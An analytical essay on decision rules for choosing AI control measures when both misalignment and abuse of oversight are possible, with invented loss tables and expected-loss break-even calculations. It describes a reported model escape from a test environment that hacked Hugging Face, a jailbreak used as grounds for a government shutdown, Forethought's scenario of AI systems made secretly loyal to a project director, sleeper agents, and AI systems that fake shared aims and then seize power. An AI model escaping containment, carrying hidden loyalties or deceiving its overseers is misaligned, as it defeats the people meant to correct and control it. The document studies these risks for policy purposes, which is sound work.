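# Decision rules for choosing AI control measures when misalignment and abuse of power are both possible

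## Two dangers, and measures that reduce one while raising the other

An AI control measure is a law, institution or technical device that lets someone monitor, restrict or stop the development or use of artificial intelligence. The usual reason for wanting one is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and in the worst case humans cannot stop it. But control measures also create a danger of their own, abuse of oversight, in which those who hold control powers over AI use them to entrench themselves, suppress rivals or seize power.

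Measures that reduce the danger of misalignment often increase the danger of abuse of power, and vice versa. Centralizing measures put fewer people in charge of decisions about AI, which makes a dangerous system easier to stop but gives those people more power to abuse. Decentralizing measures spread AI capability, or decisions about it, among more people, which makes it hard for anyone to dominate the rest with AI but also hard for anyone to halt a system that has gone wrong. A legislature choosing between them does not know which danger is greater and may have to act before it finds out. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers several rules for such a choice, but they do not all lead to the same answer.

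### One case of each danger

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had broken out of its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "unprecedented". It is an imperfect example of misalignment because the test itself prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The model was doing the kind of thing it had been prompted to do, but outside the environment where it was supposed to do it. A sceptic can attribute this to poor containment, while someone more worried will see a small version of the real problem, a system that breaks through any barrier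 to pursue its task.

The abuse case is just as contested. By mid-June 2026 the US government had already used a shutdown power against a model from Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives both sides in its summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The government claimed that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, meaning a way round the model's safeguards, that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that regulators already knew about it and that competing models had it too. No independent technical standard existed to settle the matter, and there was open political antagonism towards the company. The shutdown was legitimate oversight if officials acted in good faith on a real threat, but abuse if they used the jailbreak as a pretext to hurt a company they disliked. The journal's summary treats it as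 abuse. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have such a power, with guardrails against arbitrary use.

### Four measures and what each does to both dangers

Emergency shutdown authority is the most direct measure under discussion. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and a firm that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million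 a day. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

The bill would help against misalignment by letting someone with legal authority act while a company hesitates. But it excludes incidents that arise in structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would also raise the risk of abuse, because one department could switch off the main product of any large AI company on grounds that outsiders may be unable to check. Shutdown powers over communications are a discouraging precedent. In *digital kill switches how tyrannical governments stifle political dissent*, the Rutherford Institute, an advocacy group, quotes the law professor David Kaye as saying that these powers have spread from despotic regimes to governments that have the rule of law. The precedent is only an analogy, but it shows that democratic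 institutions alone do not prevent the use of such powers.

The balance between the two dangers depends heavily on who controls the kill switch. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also make a switch compulsory but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Senate declined to fast-track the bill in September 2026 after Senator Rand Paul objected. Leaving the decision to companies gives officials less power to abuse, but it relies on executives to turn off their own source of revenue, possibly within hours and on thin evidence. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that a shutdown power becomes a political or commercial weapon if it is too concentrated, and is useless when it matters most if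 it is too diffuse.

Chip tracking is a less dramatic measure. Advanced AI runs on large numbers of specialised chips, and a tracking scheme would let an authority know where they are and who has them. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. One of the five failure modes they identify is the difficulty of physically locating the AI system. A register of chips would help with that, but not with the legal uncertainties or the on-site backup power that kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

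The same register would show its holder where every competitor's computing power is located. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotage among the ways a leading AI project could prolong its lead. The register would make either easier. It only provides information, though, and would be much more dangerous if its holder could also order shutdowns, so the two measures are worth judging together as well as separately.

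A single state-backed project goes further than either, because it would bring the most advanced AI development, and the computing power for it, under one government authority. Forethought notes that a US congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and that governments might centralise to keep powerful systems away from terrorists and rival states. Centralising might also reduce the risk of misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites the common view that competitive races between firms or states reward reckless development. One national project would end the race at home, but not the race with other countries, which it might even intensify. It would also leave only one project to inspect and, if necessary, stop. However, Forethought considers the risk of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher when only one project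 is at the frontier.

Open release of model weights reduces the danger of abuse of power but raises the danger from misalignment. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or strip out its safety training. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot switch them off. The British government made a related point when it rejected a kill switch in September 2026, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was under development elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

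Yet open release also works against concentrated power, because no single company or ministry can then deny everyone else the technology. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that it lets independent and poorly funded researchers study safety, so even its effect on misalignment is not purely bad. They regard the net effect on both dangers as uncertain for now, while thinking it likely that in some realistic situations the two trade off. The worry about dependence is not confined to theorists. In a survey by the technology company Proton, 74% of respondents feared losing access to services, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, which sets the result against European concern about a US government switch for cloud services. (Proton sells a European alternative to American cloud services, so the figure deserves some discount.)

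### How control over AI could become control over a country

Forethought argues that control of an AI project could threaten a democracy in a way that control of a car company does not. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to administer and workers to turn up, and any of these people can refuse. AI that surpasses top human experts could remove that check. Forethought identifies three risk factors.

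The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a military that replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The military wouldn't have to automate its whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

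The second is hidden loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution while secretly advancing one person's interests. At present, inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system takes a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems take over AI research, a chief executive could have them build the loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until one of them is running military equipment. Researchers have already demonstrated crude "sleeper agents", models that hide their behaviour until a trigger appears. It is unclear whether auditors could catch a sophisticated one, because detection methods will improve too.

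The third factor is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Forethought expects developers to withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons. This control measure is sensible in itself, but it also means that a few executives or officials will have tools that nobody else can match or even assess.

One of Forethought's scenarios shows the three factors working together inside a state-backed project. In 2030 the US government launches "Project Prometheus" under a director with very broad authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will weaponise the technology, he has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him, and no outside body is capable enough to detect it. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict,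 combat robots surround the White House. The scenario is useful because the director begins with a safety motive, but it is hypothetical. The three factors concern AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published, and the first two also require institutions such as the military to deploy AI on a large scale. Forethought proposes remedies, including audits for hidden loyalties, and thinks they could make the danger very small.

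### Whether alignment itself raises the risk of misuse

Alignment is the technical work of getting AI systems to try to do what their designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it is too optimistic to see alignment as the one response to misalignment that gives nobody extra power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with the wrong goals would have a reason to gather both, and to disempower humanity if it could. Critics reply that the drawbacks of extreme power-seeking may outweigh its benefits to the system, or that an AGI might act on many learned habits rather than pursue one goal single-mindedly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer both objections at length but claim only that the argument is credible,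 not established.

Successful alignment would allow an AGI's operators to abuse its power. The AGI would do what they want, and by assumption it could dominate everyone else. Operators could not exploit a misaligned system this way, because a long and complicated plan to subjugate a country fails if the system does not reliably carry it out.

Simon Friederich, whose work Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on, treats it as true by definition that alignment raises the risk of misuse, because fully aligned AGI does what its operators want, whatever that is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that in principle alignment need not raise this risk. When a system serves the goals of a group, the group's members can use it against people outside the group, whose interests count for nothing in the system's goals. But the concept of alignment doesn't fix the size of the group. If the group includes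 every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it, and the argument from definition fails. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system could be aligned enough to prevent an AI takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. But partial alignment might also do little to prevent a takeover and still be enough for a single catastrophic misuse.

Some measures that reduce the risk of misalignment probably make abuse of power easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique, trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and it works for bad preferences as well as good ones. Whoever controls a model can use it to overwrite earlier, more benevolent training. The developers of constitutional AI, a related method, acknowledged that their work makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction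 from outside, has the same problem, since people who can correct a system can also repurpose it.

This argument is plausible but not empirically established. It extrapolates from present language models to AGI, and the paper calls the matter necessarily speculative. The paper does not conclude that anyone should give up on alignment, and it says many governance measures, such as those that slow a race, could reduce one danger without increasing the other. It also uses "misuse" to cover more than abuse of oversight. A criminal who tricks a public chatbot into helping with a weapon misuses AI without having any control power over it. The two categories overlap when a system's designers, or the government that directs them, turn it against everyone else.

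### Risk and deep uncertainty

A legislature choosing AI control measures faces deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The choice would be easier under risk in the technical sense, where the chooser does not know what will happen but does know the odds, as an insurer with decades of fire records does.

The choice between control measures looks much more like the second. There is no record of AI takeovers or AI-enabled coups from which to calculate a frequency. The existing evidence can be read in different ways, so people who disagree about the Hugging Face breach or the action against Anthropic will estimate different odds from the same events. They also disagree about the model. Someone who starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal will worry most about the AI, while someone who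 starts from the history of coups will worry most about the person giving it orders. It is even unclear who might abuse power, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard it as open whether private firms or governments will eventually develop AGI.

Even so, the parties may well agree on how each measure would perform if a given danger were real, while disagreeing about how likely that danger is. Their agreement about performance is enough to draw up a table.

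### An invented example

Suppose a government has three options. It can centralize, with a single licensed project, a shutdown power and chip tracking. It can decentralize, with many developers, openly released model weights and no central shutdown power. Or it can adopt a bounded measure, a central power limited in scope, divided among several holders and set to expire. Losses run from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst outcome considered). The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

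| Option | Loss if misalignment is the real danger | Loss if abuse of oversight is the real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Centralize | 70 | 60 |
| Decentralize | 100 | 10 |
| Bounded measure | 85 | 25 |

If misalignment is the real danger, centralizing has a loss of 70, because a shutdown can come too late or fail. Decentralizing has the full loss of 100, since nobody can recall the copies. If abuse is the real danger, centralizing has a loss of 60 and decentralizing only 10, which allows for some abuse by whoever still controls a powerful system. The bounded measure's losses fall between the other two in both columns, on the assumption that a narrower, shared power is slower to use and harder to abuse. The sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order, so going from 10 to 25 is exactly as bad as going from 70 to 85.

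The two-column table is a simplification. A complete table would also need a column for the case where both dangers are real and one for the case where neither is. Forethought describes an example of the first, in which a would-be ruler stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and stays in power until they seize it for themselves. In the second, AI stays controllable, officials don't abuse their power, and the options differ only in ordinary burdens such as paperwork and delay.

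## Estimating the odds and minimising expected harm

The most familiar rule for such a choice is to minimise expected loss. For each option, the government multiplies the loss in each possible case by the probability of that case and adds the results, then picks the option with the smallest total. This requires a probability for each danger, and the parties cannot agree on those probabilities.

Defenders of the rule argue that a government relies on probabilities even when it doesn't state them. If it centralizes, it accepts more danger of abuse in return for more protection against misalignment, which lowers expected harm only if misalignment is likely enough. Officials who centralize without giving a number are still judging the odds, but nobody else can check their judgement. If they write the number down, others can challenge it and see whether they revise it when new evidence comes in.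 Stating numbers also makes disagreements easier to spot, since two ministers may both call an AI takeover "very unlikely" when one means one in a million and the other means one in twenty.

Forecasters have had some success with political events that look unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the collective estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That same week, Al Jazeera published an article whose headline ruled out an invasion. This is one example, picked with hindsight, but it shows that estimates can have some value even without data on how often similar events have happened.

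A choice implies certain odds only in the sense that those odds would justify it to someone trying to minimise expected loss. A government that follows a different rule, such as guarding against the worst outcome, could centralise without believing that misalignment is likely.

### Applying the rule to the invented example

Let p be the probability that misalignment is the real danger in the invented table. The probability that abuse is the real danger is then 1 − p, because the table leaves out the cases where both are real or neither is. The expected losses are:

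- Centralize: 70p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 10p
- Decentralize: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p
- Bounded measure: 85p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 60p

Decentralizing and the bounded measure have the same expected loss when 10 + 90p = 25 + 60p, which gives p = 0.5. The bounded measure and centralizing have the same expected loss when 25 + 60p = 60 + 10p, which gives p = 0.7. So decentralizing is best below 0.5, the bounded measure is best between 0.5 and 0.7, and centralizing is best above 0.7.

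Centralizing needs such a high p because it does badly in both columns. Its expected loss stays between 60 and 70 whatever the odds. Decentralizing is much riskier, with an expected loss that ranges from 10 to 100. Misalignment has to be more than 7/3 times as likely as abuse before centralizing is the best choice.

This analysis takes the losses in the table as given. But people who agree about p may still disagree about how much protection a centralized project would provide, which is hard to estimate for a real proposal.

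### One Western AGI project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the West merged its AGI efforts into one project. It is a rough research note that assigns no losses, but it discusses three variables that would determine them: racing, concentration of power and information security.

Ending the race between Western companies might bring less benefit than expected. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

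Merging AI development into a single project could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling all Western computing power might speed up American development, and a bigger lead would give the US more time to pause when the systems become dangerous. But China might centralize in response or try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find a pause politically harder even with a bigger lead.

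Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the competitors who have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, so the rest of the world would have less access to them. It would also become more entangled with the US government, since a president can work far more closely with one project than with several. The government could design safeguards into the project, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. However, these safeguards would depend on government policy, which is easier to reverse than the pressure on competing companies to sell good products to survive.

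A single project has fewer separate systems to secure and better access to government protection, but it is also a more attractive target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought thinks the model weights would be harder to steal, but attackers would try harder. The added security would probably do more to keep the weights from weaker groups than from China, which has the resources and motive to mount a serious attack.

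Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, and does not think it would significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. This matters for the first column of the invented table, where centralizing has a loss of 70 and the bounded measure has a loss of 85. If centralizing also had a loss of 85 there, it would be no better than the bounded measure against misalignment and much worse against abuse, so no value of p would make it the best choice.

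Forethought puts more weight on its warning against being very sure that centralising would be good than on its verdict. It says the verdict could be wrong if several companies prove impossible to secure, if regulators fail to restrain a domestic race, or if China does not speed up much. Forethought also puts the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and has not modelled how the two risks trade off. A reader with a higher estimate could accept much of the analysis and still prefer one project. Forethought also thinks the difference between a well-run and a badly run project is much larger than the difference between one project and several.

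### How bad a human takeover is compared with an AI takeover

Expected loss depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. The invented table puts both dangers on one scale, but people disagree widely about how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover.

A post announcing Forethought's later report on AI-enabled coups argued that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, work on preventing coups would be worthwhile because so few people were doing it. The author assumed this ratio for the sake of argument, having argued elsewhere that human takeover might be the worse of the two. Commenters replied that the ratio could justify preferring a human takeover. Suppose that an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future, that a human takeover destroys a tenth of it, and that a human takeover prevents an AI takeover by ending the race that makes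 one likely. Then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human takeover. At a 20% chance, for example, the expected loss from AI takeover is 20% of the future's value, compared with a certain loss of 10% from human takeover.

Other participants doubted that a human takeover would do much to prevent an AI takeover. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the systems to seize power, because most people would oppose the plan, and this gives misaligned systems an easy chance to take power themselves. If the systems do hand over power, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The race between countries might also continue after the coup.

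One of these participants nevertheless accepted that anyone who believes the one-tenth ratio has to be careful about how each measure against coups affects the chance of AI takeover. At that ratio, a measure that cuts the chance of a coup by five percentage points does net harm if it raises the chance of AI takeover by more than half a point. Alignment audits pass this test easily because they can catch both secret loyalties and misaligned goals, but opposing a single centralized project might fail it. Another participant guessed that such a project would increase the risk of human takeover but reduce the risk from misalignment, a more favourable view than Forethought had taken in 2024.

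The same ratio changes the break-even points in the invented example. If we multiply every loss in the abuse column by a weight k, they become k/(1 + k) and 7k/(3 + 7k).

| Weight on the abuse column | Decentralize is best | Bounded measure is best | Centralize is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | p below 0.09 | p from 0.09 to 0.19 | p above 0.19 |
| One (the original table) | p below 0.50 | p from 0.50 to 0.70 | p above 0.70 |
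| Two | p below 0.67 | p from 0.67 to 0.82 | p above 0.82 |

Two governments that both put p at 0.4 could therefore make opposite choices. A government that accepts the weights in the original table should decentralize, while one that thinks abuse is a tenth as bad as in that table should centralize.

Davidson (2025) makes a case for a weight above one in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He first observes that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers deliberately reward AI systems for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members.

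Davidson allows for the fact that an AI or person that seizes power is not typical. An AI takeover would mean that alignment had failed in some way, but developers might have given the system decent values even though they failed to make it defer to humans. The people most willing to seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed or manipulative, and some might act from sadism or revenge, which seem less likely motives for an AI. However, a ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid catastrophic mistakes that a human ruler might make, unless the human followed AI advice.

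In another rough research note, Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. I would not put much weight on this as a forecast, because the argument relies on how well current models behave, and behaviour during training is weak evidence about the values of a system that has just defeated its overseers. Davidson also points out that developers will increasingly train systems on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and that such systems might use the future for things with little value to humans.

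Abuse of oversight also includes many cases besides permanent dictatorship. An official who shuts down a disfavoured company's model does far less damage than a ruler whom nobody can remove. The loss in the abuse column has to be an average over all these cases, so even someone who agrees with Davidson about takeovers could give the column a weight below one.

### What experts estimate

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts on both dangers with the same method. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of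 harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse.

The experts estimated an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With "pragmatic", cost-effective mitigations, the estimate fell to 11%. Mitigations lowered the estimate for misalignment by 8 points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. On these figures, the panel considered the two dangers about equally likely.

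The estimates are too uncertain to settle which option is best in the invented example. Dividing 17 by the sum of 17 and 18 gives a p of about 0.49, just on the decentralizing side of the first break-even point. But replacing the 18 with the ends of its confidence interval gives a range for p of 0.41 to 0.58, and at the upper end the bounded measure is better than decentralizing. Centralizing would be best only if the misalignment estimate were at least 42%. If abuse is only a tenth as bad as the table assumes, though, centralizing is best across the whole range.

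This calculation is only an illustration, because the survey categories do not match the two columns. Power centralization covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources, including in private companies, and its definition emphasises inequality rather than officials abusing control powers. Misaligned systems also appear in a separate category, dangerous capabilities, which had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. The calculation leaves out the chance that both catastrophes happen, and assumes the options are equally good if neither does. The rubric also puts very different harms on one level, so it does not show which is worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong on the level for more than 100 million deaths rather than the one for one million.

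There are also reasons to discount the absolute numbers. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and they rated only their own fields, where their concern may be greatest. The panelists were risk specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average and gives little indication of how far that average may be from the truth. All the answers predate the Hugging Face breach and the US government's action against Anthropic in 2026.

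### The objection that the probabilities have no basis

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that surveys of this kind cannot supply the probabilities needed to minimise expected harm. They say there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events like those in an insurer's records. Human extinction from AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can instead use a model to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how the frequency of impacts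 falls with size and how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable model exists for technological progress and politics.

Estimates of the odds rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

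Comparing track records is not a workable way to decide whose estimates of rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and only slightly on those. To have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, we would need around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone being able to tell.

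They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction either, and that limiting access to AI might even increase the chance of catastrophe. Anyone applying the rule is therefore multiplying a guess about the odds by a guess about the consequences, and may be wrong even about whether a restriction raises or lowers the risk.

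Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify the estimate behind it. This is persuasive when not restricting people is harmless, but less so when it may expose everyone to a danger that many of them also reasonably refuse to accept.

### Ranges and break-even points

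Narayanan and Kapoor claim in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that claim either. Unreliable probabilities are a reason to distrust a case for centralizing that relies on precise estimates, but they don't show that decentralizing is safe.

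It is better to work backwards from the decision than to defend a single estimate. In the original example, centralizing is best whenever p is above 0.7, so the parties only have to decide whether p exceeds that threshold. If every party's estimate lies between 0.75 and 0.95, they can agree on a policy while still disagreeing about the odds. Near a break-even point, the two options on either side have nearly the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one adds little expected harm.

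A range for p is useful when several people have to decide together and cannot agree on its average value, because they can check whether their disagreement extends across a break-even point. A single decision-maker needs only the average, however wide the spread around it, because the expected-loss formulas above are straight lines in p. Bates had a different reason for preferring to show the whole distribution in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but argued that such averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

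Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor identified a weakness in this method. A policymaker needs to know what a measure would change, and an overall probability of doom doesn't show this. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies already work on controlling their systems in order to sell them. The invented example avoids the problem by assuming that p stays the same whichever option the government picks. But centralizing may make misalignment more likely if it provokes China into a faster race. The government would then need a separate p for each option or have to include the effect in the losses.

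Uncertainty about the losses also makes the break-even points uncertain. Reducing the weight on abuse from one to a tenth lowered the threshold for centralizing from 0.7 to 0.19, a much larger shift than the survey's confidence interval produced. When the parties' estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, or they cannot agree on where it is, minimising expected loss helps them identify what they disagree about but does not give them a common choice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments look instead for policies that help across a range of risk estimates.

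## Guarding against the worst outcome

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The chooser picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s by treating a decision as a game against nature, an imagined opponent that always picks the state of the world that is worst for the chooser.

In the invented example, the worst loss is 70 for centralizing, 85 for the bounded measure and 100 for decentralizing, so maximin selects centralizing. The result is the same whether p, the probability that misalignment is the real danger, is 0.9 or 0.01, so a legislature can apply the rule without agreeing on p.

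The rule's independence from p is also its main weakness. At p = 0.01, centralizing has an expected loss of about 60 and decentralizing about 11, yet maximin still picks centralizing. Misalignment is the worse case under every option (70 against 60, 100 against 10, 85 against 25), so the losses from abuse don't affect the result. The choice would stay the same even if the loss from abuse under a centralized project were 84 instead of 60. Maximin also doesn't account for regret, the gap between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same case. Centralizing's loss is 30 points lower than decentralizing's if misalignment is the real danger, but 50 points higher if abuse is.

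### When worst-case reasoning is apt

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to defend principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he did not think it suited most decisions. He thought it plausible when the chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the odds, cares little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and can hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, who applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in 2006, added that the outcomes must be realistic. Otherwise anyone could block a policy by inventing a terrible enough outcome for it.

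The choice between control measures meets some of these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments give good reason to distrust estimates of the odds, and few people could accept an AI takeover. But centralizing, the option maximin picks in the invented example, guarantees only that the loss will be no worse than 70 out of 100. A government would surely care about doing better than that, and decentralizing would reduce the loss to 10 if abuse turned out to be the real danger. Rawls's conditions suit a chooser who has a tolerable option to fall back on, and centralizing is not tolerable enough.

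Gardiner's condition also reintroduces a rough judgement about probability. Someone who considers an AI takeover fanciful will drop the misalignment column, and maximin then picks decentralizing, with a worst loss of 10, while someone who considers it barely realistic will keep the column and centralize. A small disagreement about what is realistic can therefore reverse the policy, whereas under expected loss a small change in p changes the choice only near a break-even point.

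The precautionary principle is a looser form of the same caution. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis of the threat that AI poses to human existence, international law has since extended the principle to public health and dangerous technologies. Lawyers have not settled whether it obliges governments to act or merely justifies action, or how much weight costs and benefits should have. Unlike maximin, the principle does not rank options, so it cannot determine which action a government should take when several dangers are uncertain.

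### Extinction as the worst case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is one of the main arguments for strong central control. He suggests that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to stop individuals from acting, the world has little ability to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that almost any action will appeal to somebody.

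Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes part of this scenario, in which governments might have to ban nuclear physics or eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current. Deterrence cannot work when millions of people could each destroy a city, because even one who doesn't care about the consequences could do it. The remaining protection is to watch everyone closely enough to intervene in time, and to make sure no country opts out. Bostrom concludes that stabilizing a vulnerable world would take much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

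The vulnerable world hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom says that arguing for its truth is not a primary purpose of his paper. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* gives a definition in which devastation begins at the death of 15% of the world's population or a lasting fall of more than half in global GDP, so the hypothesis does not require extinction. Someone who reasons from the worst case needs only to accept that a technology capable of such devastation may exist. Advanced AI could be one if its developers released the weights and a single careless user could cause a catastrophe.

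In response to a similar worry, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence.

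The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several models near the frontier in 2025 were trained with slightly more operations than the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would search for existing chips and track new ones.

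The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If this continued, in a little over four years a training run small enough to escape monitoring would produce a model as capable as one trained at today's upper limit. The authorities would eventually have to watch consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To check that nobody does forbidden research, officials would interview researchers, monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

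Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and centralizing AI infrastructure could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is far more likely to concentrate power dangerously. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt by treaty would prevent this and give governments time to prepare. To guard against abuse of the treaty itself, they suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency.

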